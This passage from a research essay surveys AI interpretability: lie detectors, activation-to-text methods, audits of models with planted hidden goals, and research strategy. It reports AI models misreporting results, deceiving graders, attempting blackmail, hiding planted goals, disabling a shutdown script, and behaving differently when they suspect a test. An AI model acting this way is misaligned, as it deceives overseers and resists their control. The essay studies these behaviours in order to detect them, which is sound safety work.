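All this is fairly strong evidence against a single basic mechanism that produces every lie. It is much harder to tell whether models have a family of mechanisms for lying or lie using ordinary components, because a probe that has learned the wording of one dataset fails on the next in either case. Under both explanations, a detector's record on known kinds of lies gives an auditor little evidence about whether it will detect a new kind.

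### Why nobody knows for certain what a model believes

These experiments also depend on labels that may be wrong. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and researchers have to infer the belief. Ying and colleagues, for instance, counted a model as lying if it changed its answer after a user claiming expertise in the subject disagreed. The model may have been flattering the user, or it may have come to believe the new answer, in which case it wasn't lying.

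The problem remains even when a model is trained to lie. Researchers often test audit methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It might know the claim is false, have come to believe it, or repeat it by reflex without any belief about it. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

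Checking a lie detector is partly circular, because establishing that a model's output contradicts its beliefs is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set of verified lies will contain only lies that some method could already detect.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get around this with 13 model organisms that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type, for example, believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the belief appeared in the written reasoning, then checked whether the model used it elsewhere, such as in choosing feminine endings when translating into French. The models built on the newer of two Qwen versions did so in 78% of cases. The researchers then compared detectors on these model organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average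 of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

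The Goldowsky-Dill design still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it could rank lies above honest answers to some extent. But the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no labelled lies to use in correcting the threshold.

Fine-tuning may not be why this probe failed, because the probe also did badly on an ordinary model prompted to hide the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

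A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a score of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was partly biased in its favour, because they had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are far from achievable.

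### Translating activations into words

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 instead turn a model's activations into text, which an auditor can read without knowing what to look for or tracing any circuits.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another model, then use reinforcement learning to reduce the average of

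‖h − reconstruction from z‖².

A description is therefore good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked them in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on it, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

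The method can also reveal when a model suspects that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour less informative. The descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if the descriptions track what the model represents. The researchers warn against reading the rate as a probability.

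The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, for instance, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions that way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

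The Jacobian lens is simpler and much cheaper to apply. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same and later positions. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get one matrix, J_ℓ, which should remove whatever is peculiar to a single prompt. They then apply it to an activation and convert the result to words in the same way that the model produces its output:

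word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W is the model's usual matrix for scoring tokens and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails in a test scenario that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, the list included "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for words about being tested, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Its suspicion that it was being tested had therefore been hiding a harmful tendency, though it still declined in the great majority of runs.

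These word directions also behave somewhat like reusable primitives. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. But when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The model may therefore keep a small set of concepts in a common format that many of its parts can use, while also doing a great deal of processing that doesn't use that format.

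If so, an auditor can read the concepts a model is reasoning with and still miss whatever it does automatically. The paper acknowledges that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not appear in the lens at all. The lens also works best for concepts that fit in a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds variables but not the algorithm that computes them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that at 33 of 34 layers in GPT-2 small and medium, the lens did worse than an older method that leaves out J_ℓ. Those models are tiny, and Anthropic tested far more capable ones, so the lens may need a model that already reasons in this way.

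### Audits of models with planted goals

The most thorough test of such tools is a full audit, in which the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a standard target for such audits, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly tries to please reward models. This is the same model that named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, then taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

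Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model represented internally that it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just that it favoured chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Typically, the agent asked the model for a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations and found references to known reward-model biases.

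Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In earlier work they had helped only when researchers trained them on the invented documents, which suggests they worked partly by finding incriminating text. Ordinary search also did very well when the agent had only the pretraining data, which contained the documents. Agents that also had the later training data did worse, because they assumed the cause was there and searched there.

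The natural language autoencoder also had weaknesses. It did not help agents find significantly more odd behaviours, and a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

The Jacobian lens found the same goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a normal version of the model. Shone and Dunlap instead searched for hidden behaviours by comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning.

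### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

This goal suits methods that produce words, because Marks and colleagues planted it by having the model read about it. The model therefore had a ready-made concept of reward-model bias for the tools to find. A goal that developed gradually from rewards might not match any concept that has a name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

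Cooney and colleagues have similar doubts about their own model organisms. They made these by prompting a model to behave in a certain way and training it on the outputs, so the lies may resemble prompted lies more than lies that emerge on their own. They also didn't train the models to evade the detectors, so the results may not hold for a model under pressure to do so. In other respects, model organisms could be unrealistically hard to audit, since researchers often train them to hide their flaws.

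MacDiarmid and colleagues' model organism is probably closer to a natural case. It learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved in other ways it hadn't been trained to. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. But the researchers had first trained the model on documents describing how to cheat, and the words already appeared after that training. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal.

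Better evidence comes from flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led them to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This was a real discovery, but the mistake was harmless and already visible in the model's answers.

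### What an unreliable detector is worth

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 against a view he used to hold, that interpretability would be the one dependable way to catch a deceptive model. Many people have hoped this because a model can say whatever its auditors want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. However, interpretability doesn't meet the standard that this view sets for behavioural tests. Its tools make errors and miss things, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether the tools missed it. Nanda therefore doubts that any current approach will give highly reliable protection against systems far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough, perhaps with the help of AI researchers.

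Nanda doesn't conclude that the work is useless. An unreliable signal still helps if its errors are independent of other methods' errors. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a serious lie, and a probe catches 73% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest conversations. About one alarm in 1,400 will be real. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about one in 20 conversations flagged by both will be real, but requiring both flags will catch only 53% of the lies. An auditor who investigates whatever either detector flags will catch 93%, with about twice as many false alarms as with one detector.

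It is unclear how independent the errors are in practice. Encouragingly, reading the written reasoning worked on the trained model organisms, where probes mostly failed. But on the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous knowledge, the benchmark's standard probe and a language model that read the transcript both failed. Natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and written reasoning may also miss the same cases, since all three depend on what a model can put into words.

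Auditors may soon need these methods more because models' written reasoning, the basis of the most successful detector in Cooney and colleagues' comparison, may become less informative. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), UK AISI expects that this reasoning could get harder to read as models become more capable, particularly if they get better at controlling what they write. Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that models can already do some of their reasoning without writing it down.

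Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case of this kind from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and its script included a variable indicating it had used none. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it meant the variable to mislead whatever was grading the task, but none of this reasoning appeared in what it wrote. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so cases like it would test a deception detector more realistically than most model organisms. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believed about its own work before they could say whether the detector was right.

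## Where research effort should go under each possibility

Nobody knows how compositional frontier models are, so research groups have to decide what to work on without knowing. They have four main options:

- full reverse engineering, which tries to explain a whole model in terms of its parts;
- tools for monitoring and investigation, such as probes and methods that turn activations into text;
- models that developers train to be easier to decompose;
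- tests of behaviour, which need no access to a model's internals.

### What each line of work would yield

Full reverse engineering depends more than other research on whether model behaviour is compositional. If it is, reverse engineering could let an auditor reason about behaviour nobody has tested, and perhaps support a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. If behaviour is partly compositional, reverse engineering would explain some abilities well and leave gaps of unknown importance. If behaviour isn't compositional at all, reverse engineering produces a list of special cases too long for anyone to finish.

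Monitoring tools need only a signal that accompanies the behaviour they look for, so they are less affected when a full explanation is impossible. They would still work better on a compositional model, because a detector for a part the model reuses should work in new situations.

How much we can infer from behavioural tests also depends on the model's mechanism, though less obviously. A few hundred well-chosen sums will expose most faults in a model that adds column by column, but if the model uses a lookup table with 10,000 entries, 9,999 correct answers are no evidence that the last entry is right. Even so, a test always shows what the model did on that input, whether or not anyone can explain it.

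Models trained to be decomposable would replace ordinary models, so their value depends less on how ordinary models work than on why ordinary models are hard to explain. If nothing in training discourages tangled mechanisms, a different training method may fix the problem. But if the tasks have no compact solution, a decomposable model will do them badly.

### A worked example with invented numbers

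The payoffs below are invented. They represent how much one more team would reduce risk, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Line of work | Compositional | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring and investigation | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Models easier to decompose | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests of behaviour | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The figures for decomposable models would be 8, 8 and 4 if developers were certain to use such models for real work, but the table is based on only a one in four chance that they will.

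Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that models are compositional and a 40% chance of each alternative. The expected payoff of monitoring tools is

0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.2,

compared with 2.8 for reverse engineering, 2.8 for behavioural tests and 1.6 for decomposable models. The team should work on monitoring tools.

Let p be the probability that models are compositional, with the rest divided equally between the other two possibilities. Reverse engineering is worth 1 + 9p and monitoring tools are worth 2.5 + 3.5p, so reverse engineering is the better choice when p exceeds about 27%. Behavioural tests are the best choice only if the team is very pessimistic. For example, if the team gives a 10% probability to models being compositional, and 20% and 70% to the other two possibilities, behavioural tests are worth 2.4 and monitoring tools 2.1.

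The payoff of 10 assumes that researchers finish before anyone needs the result. If they have an 80% chance of finishing in time, and late work is worthless, p has to exceed 46% before reverse engineering is the better choice. If that chance is below 60%, even a team certain that models are compositional should choose monitoring tools. Two teams can therefore agree about compositionality but choose differently because they disagree about deadlines.

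The choice also depends on how likely developers are to use decomposable models. At the original 20%, 40% and 40%, these models are the best option if that likelihood exceeds 50%.

Using the same numbers, finding out in advance which possibility is true would raise a team's expected payoff from 3.2 to 4.4, because the team could choose the best option in each case. A field with many teams should also spread its effort across problems, because each additional team on the same problem usually adds less.

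### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, researchers might try to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. The team starts with the simplest methods and develops new ones only if those fail.

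In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's representation of being tested revealed misbehaviour. The best method subtracted one direction, derived from a single pair of prompts, from the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

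Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think complete reverse engineering is still far off. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models partly repair themselves when researchers ablate a component, which makes the results hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many turns, whereas most circuit methods explain the prediction of one token. Each token a model writes involves a random choice and affects all later ones, so even a perfect account of single predictions would leave much of an agent's behaviour unexplained.

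The team also regrets how it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders more accurate at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how much accuracy an auditor would need. It learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often disappointed but helped find things nobody was looking for.

A companion post from Google DeepMind describes the new aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For instance, if a model puts a security flaw in important code, investigators would try to establish whether it was scheming or confused. This requires much less of interpretability than a safety case does, because the evidence has to explain only one incident.

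A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning around near-term impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls reverse engineering one bet among several and argues only that an additional researcher will probably do more good elsewhere.

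### Anthropic and Goodfire

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact to produce behaviour, which is close to what a compositional account requires. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

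Urgency is much of the explanation. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to work out why. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such methods in monitoring, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

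Goodfire is betting that researchers can study a network's neurons directly. Cammarata contrasts this with using sparse autoencoders to extract features researchers assume exist. If most neurons are already understandable, AI agents can run very many experiments on them and test explanations much faster than people could. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

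The approach may not carry over to every model. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose architectures are secret. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need neurons for MLP blocks, parameter decomposition for attention, and, for the residual stream, a method that finds groups of related directions.

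Some demand for Goodfire's work comes from people who need answers quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The first serious use of an ambitious theory of how networks work could therefore be to investigate single incidents.

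### Deadlines or evidence about models

These changes do not settle whether models are compositional, though some of the stated reasons for them are relevant. If models had a small set of clean parts, we might expect years of work on sparse autoencoders to have come closer to finding them. But we would also expect these failures if models are compositional and researchers have been using the wrong units, which is roughly Goodfire's view.

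Other reasons are unrelated to compositionality. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results in the next two to five, in case advanced AI arrives that soon. It also says it would prefer fast feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, and that it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed given enough time. Anthropic's team has urgent problems that partial understanding can help with now. Both groups could reasonably have made the same choice even if they believed models were compositional.

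The changes of strategy are therefore weak evidence that models are not fully compositional. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the groups had a 90% chance of changing course if models are not fully compositional and a 70% chance if they are. Someone who started with a 20% probability that models are fully compositional should lower it to about 16%. The two decisions also shouldn't count as independent evidence, because the groups read the same papers and had trouble with the same methods.

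### The defence of full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, responds to the pragmatic turn by arguing for continuing to aim at full understanding. Gao compares studying a model from the outside to fixing a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at every step and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing those steps matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming.

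Gao also argues that understanding will stay useful longer than tricks that happen to work, because future models will probably differ a lot from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Many practical methods will certainly fail at some point, and their users can only hope that they last long enough.

Gao thinks Google DeepMind's complaint about poor feedback doesn't apply to all ambitious work. Researchers can measure whether descriptions of features are good enough to replace the real activations, and whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. Gao points to progress since the indirect-object circuit of 2022, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. More recent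 work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models that researchers trained for the purpose.

The plan is to understand small models first. If researchers had a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, they might find recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain, and then do the same for each larger model. This plan depends on compositionality across models as well as within them. If larger models mostly add new mechanisms instead of reusing old patterns, each step will be about as hard as starting again.

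One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal makes sense. Even an auditor who looked up only the details relevant to one question would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from simpler methods, but the commenter thinks ambitious work would then differ little from pragmatic work. The indirect-object circuit has both self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer, which make even this weaker goal difficult.

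A supporter of ambitious work replies that simpler tools can achieve less, even at their best. If developers use a deception detector to decide how to train a model, they may end up with a model that evades it. Deeper understanding could let them correct the cause of the deception and might be harder to evade. The supporter thinks that current approaches could make useful progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. This argument bears on the chance of finishing in time in the payoff table. If AI agents raise that chance from 50% to 80%, reverse engineering goes from never being the best choice to being the best one for anyone who puts p above 46%.

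Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find an explanation for every small region of inputs even if no single explanation covers all the regions. This is one form partial compositionality could take. An auditor would then need to know which explanation applies to a given input and what happens near the boundaries between regions.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

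The strongest results Gao cites come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models that have much less opportunity to become tangled, instead of trying to untangle an ordinary model.

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the vector). Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many channels, so different concepts tend to stay separate.

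The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average value across the training data. This is a harder test than using averages from the task's own prompts, because those can leave useful information in place. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

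One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and channels, and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

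Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using seven nodes and four connections. An attention head computes roughly

signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens so far,

and a second head writes two closing brackets if the signal is high enough. This explanation predicts a mistake. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give a signal of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list runs to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail on long lists in this way, and that ordinary models of similar ability do too.

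The researchers worked out a failure from the mechanism before they saw it, which is the kind of prediction an auditor needs. But they analysed only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some parts of these circuits also had other uses in the training data.

Later work suggests that sparse models are interpretable beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights can be explained individually. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

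For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest open models have trillions of parameters. Training also calculates an update for every weight, even those that end up as zero, so a sparse model takes far more compute to train than its number of nonzero weights suggests. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Google DeepMind likewise sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough.

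The results could still help with frontier models if researchers can connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues do this with bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. They train the pair so that a computation can start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output. The sparse model then serves as a readable stand-in for the ordinary one. These results are preliminary, and like the replacement models behind attribution graphs, a stand-in leaves unexplained whatever it fails to reproduce. Gao suggests a more modest use, in which the sparse model covers only a narrow part of what the ordinary model does.

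Weight-sparse models show that some tasks have compact solutions that a network can learn. They don't show that ordinary models are compositional, because their training method imposes that structure. The failure on long lists hints that ordinary models may solve at least one of these tasks in a similar way, though different mechanisms could produce the same mistake.

### Experiments that could tell the possibilities apart

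The most direct experiment would follow from the definition of mechanistic compositionality. Researchers would study two abilities separately, then use what they had learned to predict how the model handles a task that needs both:

1. One team explains each ability in writing, including the inputs on which it should fail.
2. Before anyone runs the model on the combined task, the team predicts its answers.
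3. A second team makes its own predictions from the model's answers on the separate tasks, without looking inside.
4. The researchers compare both sets of predictions with what the model does.

The second team is necessary because a capable model will usually get the combined task right, so anyone who predicts correct answers will score well. It is more useful to compare how well the teams predict the model's mistakes. For example, if one sparse model contained both the quotation circuit and the bracket circuit, a team could predict what happens when a string inside a list contains an opening bracket. The bracket circuit responds to the token whether or not it is inside a string, so the model should sometimes add one closing bracket too many.

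Researchers could then combine more abilities. If accuracy falls much faster than independent errors in the descriptions would explain, the parts probably interact in ways the combining rule leaves out.

In a different experiment, researchers would explain how a model performs hundreds of tasks, taken in random order, and record how many new parts each explanation requires. They should count a part as old only if its existing description correctly predicts the effect of changing that part in the new task.

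All such experiments need controls. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Here, researchers could run the same analysis on a random network, on one trained to memorise every combination and on one known to reuse its parts. If the analysis finds reusable parts in all three, it can't distinguish the possibilities.

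Sparse models predict text less well on average than ordinary models of the same size, and researchers could also test which abilities they lose. If they mainly lack knowledge of rare facts, their compact mechanisms may be enough for most reasoning. But if they mainly fail at difficult reasoning, some of the abilities that matter most for safety may have no compact mechanism.

| Result | Line of work it would favour |
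|---|---|
| Predictions from parts stay accurate as abilities combine, and new tasks need few new parts | Full reverse engineering |
| Predictions work for some kinds of ability but fail for others | Monitoring and investigation, with reverse engineering where it works |
| Predictions fail on ordinary models but work on sparse ones that lose little ability | Models easier to decompose |
| Predictions do no better than those of people who saw only behaviour, and new parts keep appearing | Tests of behaviour, with monitoring for known dangers |

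A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. The predictions might fail because the model isn't compositional, or because the team chose the wrong units or described them badly. Repeating the experiment with neurons, autoencoder features and parameter components would help separate these explanations. If the predictions fail with all three on ordinary models but succeed on networks known to reuse their parts, the ordinary models probably aren't compositional.

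Google DeepMind warns that findings about tiny models such as GPT-2 small may reflect quirks that don't generalise. Researchers could check this by running the prediction experiment on the same tasks across several sizes of one open model family. If predictions get better as the models grow, reverse engineering becomes more promising for frontier models that nobody outside the companies can study. If they get worse, success on small models would be weak evidence about the systems that most need an audit.
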